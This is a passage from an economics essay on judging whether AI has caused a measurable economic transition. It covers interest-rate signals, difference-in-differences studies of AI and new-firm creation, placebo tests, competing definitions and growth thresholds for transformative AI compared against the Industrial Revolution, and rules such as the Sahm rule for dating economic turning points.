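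During the telecoms boom, productivity growth stayed high until about 2004, several years after investment peaked. The collapse in spending therefore didn't mark the end of the technology's effects, but the boom didn't lead to permanently faster growth either. An AI crash could leave less of lasting use, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while railway track and fiber remained useful for decades.

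### What interest rates add

Long-term interest rates reflect the expectations of many more people than a few technology companies' budgets do. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish propose using them to forecast advanced AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so real rates should rise well before the growth arrives. In the simplest model,

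$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real rate, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\gamma$ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1, each extra point of expected growth adds a point to the real rate.

If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% a year after five years, the ten-year real rate with $\gamma$ at 1 would be about 13 percentage points higher than under steady 2% growth. If they thought the jump had only a 10% chance, the rate would rise by about 0.75 points. This is less than a tenth of 13 because an extra dollar is worth less to people in a future where everyone is rich, so that future has less influence on bond prices.

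Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation in many countries to test whether higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates, and found that they do. Ordinary differences in growth are only a few percentage points, though, so the relationship might not hold for growth of 30%. Their model also implies that a risk of human extinction would raise real rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. We therefore can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect prosperity or disaster.

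The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by roughly one percentage point in the year to October 2026, according to Baker. Even if the whole rise reflected a new belief in the scenario above, it would imply a probability of only about 13%. But this yield includes compensation for inflation, so it is not a real rate. In July, the Stanford tracker rated the ten-year real rate as only mild evidence of transformation.

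There are also several other explanations for the rise:

- Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, Brown reports. Lenders who expect more inflation demand a higher yield, and they may want extra compensation if they are unsure how high it will go.
- Investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher, which is the alternative explanation that Baker gives. This can raise yields on inflation-linked bonds as well.
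- Government borrowing competes with other borrowers for savings. The Trump administration has asked for $1.5 trillion in military spending for fiscal 2027, almost 70% more than in the last Biden budget.
- AI companies are competing for the same savings. Baker describes this as the generally accepted explanation for most of the rise, but doubts it.

If the last explanation is right, interest rates are high because companies are building data centers. The rates are then not independent evidence of a transition, and an analyst who counted both the rates and the investment would be counting the same evidence twice.

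An analyst could start to separate these causes by looking at the interest rates that inflation-linked bonds imply for ten to twenty years ahead, which depend less on the Federal Reserve's next few decisions. Comparing countries would also help, because American government borrowing should raise American rates the most, while expectations of a worldwide boom should raise rates almost everywhere. Timing can also rule out some causes. Mortgage rates tend to follow government bond yields, and most of their rise over the past year came in September and October 2026, which doesn't fit a sudden change in expectations at the start of the year.

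### What would make investment better evidence

Investment would be much stronger evidence if the data centers earned back what they cost. Suppose the hyperscalers invest $646 billion in a year, the assets last six years on average, and investors want a 10% return. That year's spending would have to bring in about $148 billion a year after running costs. If the companies kept investing at the same rate, the required annual amount would reach almost $900 billion by the sixth year. The money would also have to come from customers who use AI to produce something, because payments from AI startups that are spending their investors' money would only show that the boom was still going.

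In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) frames the question as one about the elasticity of demand for computation. If the price of computing halves, spending on it rises only if people use more than twice as much. For decades, use has grown roughly in line with falling prices, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed about the same. Quiggin thinks it is currently slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, in which case most of the investment would be lost. A lasting rise in customers' total spending on AI while its price falls would be evidence against that view.

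Output growth should also stay high after the building phase ends. Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. If AI investment doubled from 0.8% to 1.6% of GDP in a year, it would add roughly 0.8 points to growth before subtracting imports. If it then stayed at 1.6%, it would add almost nothing beyond its share of normal growth. A year when AI investment levels off would therefore be a much better test than any year of the boom so far. If growth stayed unusually high, and the gains were largest among the businesses that use AI, the investment would look like the start of a transition. If growth fell back once spending leveled off, the boom had probably raised it.

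## How can a break be attributed to AI?

When a series breaks soon after a new AI tool comes out, the timing is weak evidence that AI caused it, because other large changes usually happen around the same time. In 2022, for example, the Federal Reserve began its steepest rise in interest rates in four decades. Job postings for software developers peaked early that year and then fell sharply. A tax change also made American companies spread their deductions for research, including programmers' pay, over five years. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, note that all of this began before ChatGPT's release that November and plausibly affected the office jobs that AI can assist.

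The main way to attribute a break to AI is to compare groups, which cancels out anything that affects them all equally. If AI caused the break, the change should be larger in industries, places or occupations where AI tools are useful, and this difference should appear only after the tools spread.

### Difference-in-differences

The standard method subtracts the change in a less exposed group from the change in a more exposed one:

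$$\hat{\beta} = (y_{E,\text{after}} - y_{E,\text{before}}) - (y_{L,\text{after}} - y_{L,\text{before}})$$

Here $E$ is the more exposed group, $L$ is the less exposed group, and $y$ is usually the logarithm of the series. The example below uses invented numbers.

| New firms per month | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More exposed industries | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Less exposed industries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

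After 2022, the number of new firms a month grew 10% in the less exposed industries. With the same growth, the more exposed industries would have reached 2,200 a month, but they reached 2,600. The estimated effect of AI is therefore 18%, or 400 firms a month. An analyst who used raw counts instead of logarithms would subtract the less exposed group's increase of 100 from the more exposed group's increase of 600 and get 500. That is correct only if both groups would have grown by the same number of firms without AI, which is unlikely when one group is twice the size of the other.

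The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, both groups would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand, as they did in the table. If the more exposed industries had instead started at 1,700 in 2020, the same calculation for 2020–2022 would give an "effect" of nearly 18% before ChatGPT existed, and the later 18% could just be the old trend continuing.

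With many groups and dates, researchers usually fit

$$\ln y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,(E_i \times P_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $\alpha_i$ captures permanent differences between groups, $\lambda_t$ captures shocks common to all of them, $E_i$ is exposure, and $P_t$ is 1 after AI tools spread and 0 before.

### What the studies of new firms find

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) compared US industries by their exposure to AI. They measured how often people used Anthropic's Claude for each kind of work task in December 2024, then averaged these figures by occupation and industry. More than half of the narrowly defined industries had practically no exposure, so splitting them at the median roughly compares industries with some exposure to those with none.

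The number of new firms rose about 20% more in the exposed industries, according to a commercial database covering 2020–2024. But in the Census Bureau's figures through April 2025, business applications rose only 3.8% more. That figure is probably too low, because the Census data cover only about 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries. The 20% could be too high as a guide to the national total. In about a fifth of cases, an industry had no new firms in a given year, so the sample includes many tiny industries where a few extra firms make a large percentage difference.

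If the exposed sectors supply half of all applications, a 3.8% effect there would raise the national total by 1.9%. Applications in 2026 were 19% above their 2021–2024 average, so AI would account for a tenth of the rise. Most of that rise came after the study's data end, so AI's contribution may have grown since then.

Of the startups founded since 2023 that Bena and colleagues could classify, 43% sold products or services built on generative AI. This is direct evidence that AI changed what founders work on, although some of them might have started a different company without it.

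*Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* (Marchesi and Tang) also finds more new firms in US industries exposed to AI, with no change in how many firms closed. Its data end in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

The largest study, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), divided China into 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometers and counted 12.8 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. It treated a hexagon as exposed if anyone there had filed an AI patent in 2010–2019, and compared it with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, exposed hexagons gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across 10,183 exposed hexagons and eight quarters, that comes to 0.41 million firms, or 6.0% of all registrations in that period. Small firms, defined as those with registered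 capital below 1 million yuan, whatever their number of staff, account for the entire increase. Exposed hexagons gained 7.7 more small firms per quarter and 3.1 fewer large ones.

These estimates use raw counts, a serious problem because hexagons with AI patents tend to be in busier areas. Nationally, monthly small-firm registrations rose about 60% after ChatGPT's release, while large-firm registrations fell about 25%. If both changes happened at the same rate everywhere, a busy hexagon with 15 registrations of each kind per quarter would gain 9 small-firm registrations and lose 3.75 large-firm ones. A quiet hexagon with 2 of each would gain 1.2 and lose 0.5. The busy hexagon would gain 7.8 more small-firm registrations and lose 3.25 more large-firm ones, close to what the study attributes to AI. The hexagon sizes are invented, but the example shows that the result could arise even if AI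 had no effect. Estimating the effect in percentages would largely solve this problem.

China also abandoned its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The industries with the largest estimated effects include retail, entertainment and catering, which reopening would also have helped, probably most in busy areas. Comparing hexagons within a city removes the citywide effects of reopening, but not differences in its effects between the center and the outskirts.

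The economist Liya Palagashvili described early US evidence on one-person businesses in a Hoover Institution (2026) interview. She removed high-propensity applications from the Census total of business applications, leaving mostly those from people who don't plan to hire. From the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, these applications rose 26.8% in sectors where many businesses use AI and were flat in the comparison sectors. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel since 2015, a much longer check than the other studies offer. Palagashvili said the study can't establish AI as the main cause. A summary on the Mercatus Center's *Liya Palagashvili* page omits that caution and says "AI is increasing independent work".

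*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded in 2018–2021 and estimated that ChatGPT's release reduced employment by 8% at a fully exposed startup relative to an unexposed one. The average startup had an exposure of 31%, so the typical effect was much smaller. More exposed markets (combinations of an industry and a state) also formed 6% more startups, and jobs at these new firms roughly offset the losses at existing ones. If this is right, AI can increase firm creation without increasing total startup employment.

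### A break before ChatGPT

Most of these studies assume that AI's effect began in late 2022. Frank and colleagues challenge this using unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the chance that a worker in each occupation was claiming benefits, sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, and used Bai and Perron's method to search each group's series for breaks.

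| Exposure group | Breaks found since 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 |
| Second fifth | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 |
| Middle fifth | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022, June 2023 |
| Fourth fifth | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022, April 2023 |
| Highest fifth | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022, April 2023 |

All five groups have a break seven months before ChatGPT's release. Only the three most exposed groups have another break in 2023, but their unemployment risk then leveled off or fell, whereas we'd expect it to rise if AI were displacing workers.

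The exact dates in the table are less reliable than they look. The method required at least 12 months between breaks, and most of these are exactly 12 months apart, so the rule probably influenced the dates. After the break in April 2022, the next could come no earlier than April 2023, so the method could not have detected one at ChatGPT's release. The April 2022 break also appears in every group, so it can't show that exposed occupations deteriorated first. A separate quarterly comparison, in which exposed occupations began losing their usual advantage in early 2022, is better evidence for that.

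Using 2022 as the "before" period can inflate the estimated increase in unemployment risk, because that risk was unusually low that year. In computer and mathematical occupations, it averaged 2.4% in 2022 and 4.6% in 2023–2025, a rise of 87%. In construction, the least exposed group, it rose 5%. Difference-in-differences would put the relative increase at 78%, but using 2015–2019 as the baseline lowers this to 59%. Unemployment risk did rise more for computer workers than for construction workers, but the size of the difference depends on the baseline, and neither figure shows that AI was responsible.

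Frank and colleagues then tested interest rates as an alternative explanation. When they assumed that rates affect occupations the same way regardless of exposure to AI, unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation rose about 80% relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release. When they dropped that assumption, the estimate turned slightly negative and was no longer statistically significant.

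This shows that the apparent AI effect is fragile, but not that interest rates were the real cause. The Federal Reserve's policy rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT came out, so "after ChatGPT" and "when rates were high" are almost the same period. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this. The two explanations will be easier to separate if rates fall a long way while AI use keeps growing, because they then predict opposite changes for exposed workers.

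The study is also less informative about young people, many of whom can't claim unemployment benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore looked at graduates' first jobs, and found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed occupations at unusually low rates before ChatGPT. However, they acknowledge contrary evidence from payroll records through mid-2026, which show employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations roughly 19% below where it would otherwise have been. That gap remains after controlling for sensitivity to interest rates and the ability to work remotely, though it shrinks after controlling for education.

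Firm creation may have risen because higher interest rates put people in exposed occupations out of work, and some of them then started businesses. Bena and colleagues have some evidence against this. After 2022, founders in exposed industries were more likely than before to come from fast-growing employers, and no more likely to come from shrinking ones or to take a pay cut. But this evidence covers only about a third of the startups in their sample.

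The employment result in Gupta and colleagues' study is harder to defend. The cuts at exposed startups appeared within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, when the tools were far weaker than they are now and financing had just become more expensive. The result still holds when they exclude technology industries, or California and New York.

### What exposure scores also measure

An exposure score is meant to measure how much AI can do in a job, but it also tends to identify work done at a computer. Such work is easier to do from home, easier to move abroad and more common in industries that depend on cheap financing. In a Hoover Institution interview, Palagashvili agreed with the interviewer, Steven Davis, that many exposed sectors had also seen a large rise in remote work, which had made companies more comfortable hiring freelancers.

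Researchers can add these alternatives to the model:

$$\ln y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,(E_i \times P_t) + \gamma\,(R_i \times P_t) + \delta\,(E_i \times r_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $R_i$ measures how easily people can do the work remotely and $r_t$ is the interest rate. The $\gamma$ term allows remote-friendly industries to change after 2022 for their own reasons, and the $\delta$ term allows exposed industries to react differently to interest rates. Gupta and colleagues tested remote work and offshoring as alternative explanations and found no significant effect of either.

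These controls make the estimate less precise when the measures overlap. If AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.8, for instance, including both makes the standard error of AI's effect about 1.7 times as large. With only about 20 broad sectors, the larger error could easily hide a real effect.

The timing of the exposure measure also matters. Gupta and colleagues used each startup's mix of occupations just before ChatGPT's release, so the response to AI couldn't change the exposure score. Bena and colleagues used data on how people used Claude two years after that release. If a boom in software startups led to more programming questions, the boom would raise the software industry's score. Bena and colleagues got similar results with data from Microsoft's Copilot, but those data also reflect how people used AI after it had spread.

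Data on which businesses use AI would help, especially if researchers could follow the same businesses from before they adopted it. In Senate testimony, Palagashvili noted that US business surveys don't routinely link AI use to hiring and earnings.

### Late 2022 or late 2025?

AI tools improved gradually, so no single release date separates the periods before and after AI. ChatGPT's release is the usual choice because it made millions of people aware of the technology. But the AI agents of late 2025 could do far more of the work of starting a company, and the comparison between fields on arXiv also suggests the later date.

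Choosing the wrong start date can hide most or all of an effect. Suppose agents raised firm creation in exposed industries by 20% from December 2025. A study that counted everything from December 2022 to October 2026 as "after AI" would average 11 affected months with 36 unaffected ones, find an effect of about 5%, and date it three years too early. If AI had instead raised firm creation by 20% at the end of 2022 and the effect had stayed constant, a study comparing 2026 with 2023–2025 would find no effect.

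None of the firm-creation studies can say much about Stripe's date.

| Study | "After AI" begins | Data end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marchesi and Tang | ChatGPT's release | Third quarter of 2023 |
| Cai and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2022 | End of 2024 |
| Bena and colleagues, applications | After August 2022 | April 2025 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ChatGPT's release | 2025 |
| Palagashvili, in the Hoover Institution interview | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 |

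Only Palagashvili's data extend past 1 January 2026, and only by one quarter. The gap between exposed and other sectors had already become clear in the second half of 2024.

The studies also disagree about when the earlier change began, although both use data from the same Census program. Bena and colleagues find that projected employer firms in exposed sectors pulled ahead in late 2022, while Palagashvili finds little divergence in solo applications until 2024. Both could be right, since they sort sectors differently and count different kinds of business. Still, it would be odd for AI to increase the number of projected employer firms more than a year before the number of one-person businesses, which need the least help to start.

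Estimating a separate effect for each quarter is safer than estimating one average effect for the whole period after a chosen date. The quarterly estimates would show whether the gap opened in 2022, in 2025 or gradually.

### Why a gap between groups isn't the national effect

Difference-in-differences measures how much more one group changed than another. The effect on the whole economy also depends on what AI did to the comparison group. The table shows three possibilities for two groups of equal size.

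| What AI does | More exposed group | Less exposed group | Measured gap | True effect on the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creates firms only in exposed industries | +10% | 0% | 10 points | +5% |
| Creates firms everywhere | +10% | +4% | 6 points | +7% |
| Moves founders between industries | +5% | −5% | 10 points | 0% |

The first and third cases produce the same gap, but AI creates no additional firms in the third. The second case has the smallest gap and the largest national effect.

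The 6.0% figure for China therefore assumes that AI had no effect in hexagons without AI patents. The figure is too low if chatbots helped founders everywhere, and too high if some founders who registered in a technology district would otherwise have registered a few streets away. The same problem affects Gupta and colleagues' finding that job gains and losses roughly cancel out, because it comes from comparing more exposed markets with less exposed ones.

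National totals can help narrow the possible explanations. US business applications didn't grow between 2021 and 2024, so if AI had already raised them in exposed sectors, something else must have lowered applications elsewhere or held back the total.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the same method where AI can't have had an effect. If the test still shows an effect, the method or one of its assumptions is flawed.

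The simplest version uses a false date. An analyst could use the Census application figures by sector to calculate how much faster applications grew in exposed sectors than in the others in January–October 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. Repeating this for each year from 2011 to 2019 would give nine comparisons from before generative AI. The 2026 gap would be unremarkable if several of the earlier gaps were as large. Even if it were the largest of the ten, it would have had a 10% chance of being so without any AI effect, assuming 2026 was otherwise an ordinary year.

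False dates can also test whether higher interest rates could explain the pattern. The Federal Reserve also raised rates between 2015 and 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. If exposed occupations fell behind others then too, higher rates can produce this pattern without AI. Finding no effect would be less informative, because that rise in rates was smaller.

Another version uses a group that AI shouldn't affect, as in the arXiv comparison with experimental physics. When Frank and colleagues repeated their analysis of graduates for the least exposed jobs, they found no significant shortfall, which suggests that the problem wasn't just a general shortage of jobs. But when they sorted jobs by salary instead of exposure, recent graduates were also underrepresented in the better-paid ones, so the shortfall was not specific to work that AI can do.

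A placebo test helps with a problem only if it could detect that problem. Cai and colleagues randomly relabeled hexagons as exposed 100 times and found an average effect close to zero. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for their result, but the test can't detect the problem with raw counts, because randomly chosen hexagons are no busier than the rest. Their check for earlier trends would also miss this problem, since national registrations of small and large firms were fairly stable before late 2022.

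A third test used hexagons that had more firms than their AI patents would predict. The estimated effects were about 85% smaller, which Cai and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But adjusting for patents also removes much of the difference in how busy the hexagons are, so the estimates would probably shrink whether or not that explanation is right. The remaining effects had the same pattern as the main result, with more small firms and fewer large ones, as we'd expect if busier places had larger changes in both. A more useful placebo would compare hexagons in city centers with hexagons on the outskirts that had equally many registrations before 2022, using only hexagons with no AI patents. If registrations still grew more in the centers after ChatGPT's release, reopening or some other local change would be a better explanation than AI expertise.

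## How large a change would count as a transition, and what rule could declare it?

A break can be real, well dated and caused by AI, and still be small. If AI permanently raised US growth by half a percentage point, economists would care a lot, but hardly anyone would call it a singularity. People have to agree on how large a change counts as a transition before anyone can declare one, and the definitions now in use differ widely.

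### What people mean by a transition

*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the best-known definition of transformative AI: AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition includes no numerical threshold. Karnofsky led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at the time. Muehlhauser, a colleague there, explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers of the definition imagined something much smaller. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars.

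Muehlhauser adds that by a given date such an impact might only be more or less "locked in", with its effects still to come. If a transition counts as starting when the impact is locked in, it could start years before any economic series changes, and no statistical rule could detect it at the time.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times the current pace. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used a similar range, 20–30% a year, to define transformative AI.

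*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets a stricter test than Davidson's by requiring world output, as statistical agencies measure it, to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The two tests can give different results after a disaster. If output fell from 100 to 75 and then recovered to 100, growth in the recovery year would be 33%, which passes Davidson's test but not the stricter one.

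In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of whether a transition is gradual or sudden. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 18.9% a year, compared with 100% for a one-year doubling. The test can't show whether a transition has started, because it gives no result until world output has doubled within four years.

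*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible versions of the US economy at the start of 2030 but assigns them no probabilities.

| US economy at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI has changed | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
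| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues say that AI "transforms the economy" only in their extreme scenario, although growth in their substantial scenario would exceed the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Even in the extreme scenario, growth is only about half of what Davidson's definition requires.

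All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so we can't tell them apart using today's figures. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that we will learn over the next year or two how fast AI's capabilities, its use and the resulting productivity gains are rising. The published results imply that between mid-2026 and the start of 2029, output would grow roughly 2% a year in the modest scenario, 3.5% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario should therefore be obvious by 2029, but the modest one would be almost impossible to distinguish from no effect.

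*The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) defines the transition that would follow the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions by its mechanism, not by the size of the change in growth. In Galor's theory, AI can keep getting more capable for years while diminishing returns hold productivity growth steady. Eventually AI crosses a cognitive threshold and begins to innovate on its own. Growth then either settles at a much higher rate or accelerates without end.

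If Galor is right, steady productivity growth in 2026 is no evidence that a transition is far away. A rule based on economic statistics could then confirm a transition but not give warning of it. Steady growth also can't test the theory, because it fits the theory as well as it fits the view that nothing unusual is coming. Testing the theory in advance would require measuring autonomous innovation directly, for instance as the share of useful inventions that AI systems produce without human direction, and specifying the level at which growth should take off.

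### From growth rates to doubling times

Percentages this large are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into the time the economy takes to double:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The early rows below use the dates that Davidson gives for when world growth first passed each rate.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the rate comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% | 2,300 years | World output, first exceeded around 5000 BCE |
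| 0.3% | 231 years | World output, first exceeded around 1400 |
| 2.3% | 30 years | US labor productivity since late 2019 |
| 3% | 23 years | World output, first exceeded shortly after 1900 |
| 5.4% | 13 years | Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario |
| 15% | 5 years | Approximately their extreme scenario |
| 18.9% | 4 years | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's explosive growth |
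| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's one-year doubling |

World growth took more than six thousand years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then about five hundred more to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to Davidson's 30%. Davidson therefore considers such growth plausible even though it has never happened, but also notes that income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% for 150 years.

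Small differences in how growth is measured can change these numbers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the economy would double every 4.5 years in the extreme scenario, whereas the formula gives 4.8 years for growth of 15.4%. The figures differ because Korinek and colleagues measure growth as a change in logarithms, and 15.4% on that scale is 16.6% in ordinary terms.

A post by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas is more ambiguous. He advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, interpret this as growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require growth of only 15% a year.

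Whether a doubling threshold is met also depends on whether it applies to US or world output. The US produces roughly a quarter of world output. If it grew 15.4% in a year while every other country grew 3%, world output would grow only about 6%. The most extreme US scenario would therefore fall far short of every threshold for the world.

### Would the Industrial Revolution have passed?

Since Karnofsky's definition refers to the Industrial Revolution, a natural check is to apply the numerical thresholds to it. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Nobody measured output directly for most of that time, so they inferred productivity from wages and population. In the simplest version of their model,

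$$w_t = \phi - \alpha\, l_t + a_t$$

where $w$ is the real wage, $l$ is the amount of labor, $a$ is productivity (all in logarithms) and $\phi$ is a constant. The supply of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less and wages fall as the population grows. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how steeply. One way they estimated it was from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to the economy. Any wage change that population can't explain then counts as a change in productivity.

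Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and wages rose. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity had barely changed in more than three centuries. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level that the old relationship between population and wages predicted.

| England | Productivity growth per decade | Per year | Doubling time |
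| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1250–1590 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 0.2% | 350 years |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 0.5% | 142 years |

These are growth rates of total factor productivity, while the thresholds above are for output. Output grew faster because the population and the capital stock were also growing, but the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output still grew only about 2% a year between 1801 and 1831. World output didn't reach 3% growth until the twentieth century. The early Industrial Revolution therefore fails Davidson's test, Cotra's, and both parts of Christiano's. Its growth was also slower than in even the modest scenario of the three for 2030.

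An economist living through the rise in English productivity growth around 1810 might not have noticed it, even with modern statistics. Annual growth rose by about 0.3 percentage points. If English data had been as noisy as US labor productivity data was in 2013–2019, the formula used earlier implies that the change would have taken about 47 years to reach two standard errors.

Even with the whole record, historians still disagree about when growth began. A traditional view puts it around 1800, other researchers have argued for 1500 or earlier, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate 1600. The size of the later break, after 1800, is also uncertain. They estimate that productivity then grew about 5% a decade, using a model in which land became much less important to production as coal-powered steam engines replaced animals and firewood. If the model holds land's importance constant, the estimate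 rises to about 16% a decade.

The thresholds are still useful despite this failure. A threshold of 30% is meant to identify growth so fast that nobody could mistake it for an ordinary boom, not to pick out every important change. Growth that fast would also be easier to attribute to AI, because it's hard to think of anything else that could cause it. Passing such a test would be convincing evidence of a transition, but failing it is only weak evidence against one.

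Karnofsky's definition, "comparable to the industrial revolution," differs from Davidson's, "30% growth," which is about speed. The Industrial Revolution was important because modest growth continued for generations and changed how people lived. A technology could therefore meet Karnofsky's definition over a century without ever coming close to Davidson's.

A threshold set as a multiple of the earlier growth rate fits the history better. Crafts and Harley's figures imply that British output growth roughly tripled, from about 0.7% a year in the early eighteenth century. If US growth tripled from 2%, it would reach 6%, which is far below 30% but still a rate the country has never sustained for a decade in peacetime.

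### Why 30% may be too high for a useful rule

Many economists who expect AI to matter a great deal don't expect growth anywhere near 30%. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, which they say "would already be massive". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives one reason for a delay. Production is a chain of tasks, and the tasks that AI can't do limit the whole chain, so growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

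RAND compared a simulated world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, and the median difference was 2.6 points. RAND treats these results as an upper bound because they assume that fully autonomous AI is safe and works as intended. If ordinary growth is about 2% a year, even the second world would typically grow by 5% or 6%.

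If the threshold is too low, earlier technologies could pass it. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) notes that US growth reached around 5% a year in the late 1990s, with broadband contributing about one percentage point. A rule that declared a transition after one year at 5% would probably have declared one then. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) points out that this burst of productivity "petered out". Requiring growth to stay above the threshold for longer would reduce such mistakes.

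The Bennett School article also compares the extreme scenario with China's long boom. China's official growth averaged about 10% a year between 1980 and 2010, so the comparison understates how fast 15% growth is. China could also adopt technology that richer countries had already developed. A 10% threshold for national output would have detected a real transformation in China that had nothing to do with new technology at the frontier.

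### Three existing rules

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organization, decides when US recessions begin and end. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee considers depth, breadth and duration, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weaker result on another. It counted the 2020 downturn as a recession even though it lasted only two months, because the drop was so deep and widespread.

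The committee looks at several monthly series, including income, employment, consumer spending and industrial production, and has no fixed formula for combining them. It usually waits for revised data. It announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, and announced only in September 2010 that the recession had ended in June 2009. It was faster in 2020, when it announced the start of a recession after four months.

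A similar committee could date an AI transition. It would keep the date of the change separate from the date of the announcement, which Stripe's claim did not do. But a committee relies on judgment, so people who disagreed with its decision couldn't check it by redoing a calculation.

The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, requires no judgment. It takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, $\bar{u}_t$, and compares it with the lowest such average in the previous twelve months:

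$$S_t = \bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \dots, \bar{u}_{t-12})$$

If $S_t$ is at least 0.5 percentage points, the rule indicates that a recession has started. Sahm wanted the rule to trigger automatic payments to households, so speed was more important than a perfect record. It would have detected every US recession since 1970 without a false alarm, but Sahm chose the 0.5 threshold knowing when those recessions had happened.

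In July 2024 the unemployment rate reached 4.3%, after 4.1% in June and 4.0% in May. The three-month average of 4.13% was 0.53 points above the previous year's low of 3.6%, so the Sahm rule signaled a recession. None followed that year, and output kept growing. Sahm had warned that this might happen, because unemployment was rising partly from immigrants and others entering the labor force, rather than mainly from job cuts. A rule can fit fifty years of data and still fail when a series starts to move for a new reason. A rule for declaring an AI transition would be more likely to fail this way, because there has been no earlier AI transition to fit it to.

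Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon made a bet that works as a rule for productivity. Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the end of 2019 to the end of 2029, and Gordon wins if it doesn't. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that digital technology will bring another boom. Although the two men expect different outcomes, they agreed in advance on the data series, starting point, threshold and end date.

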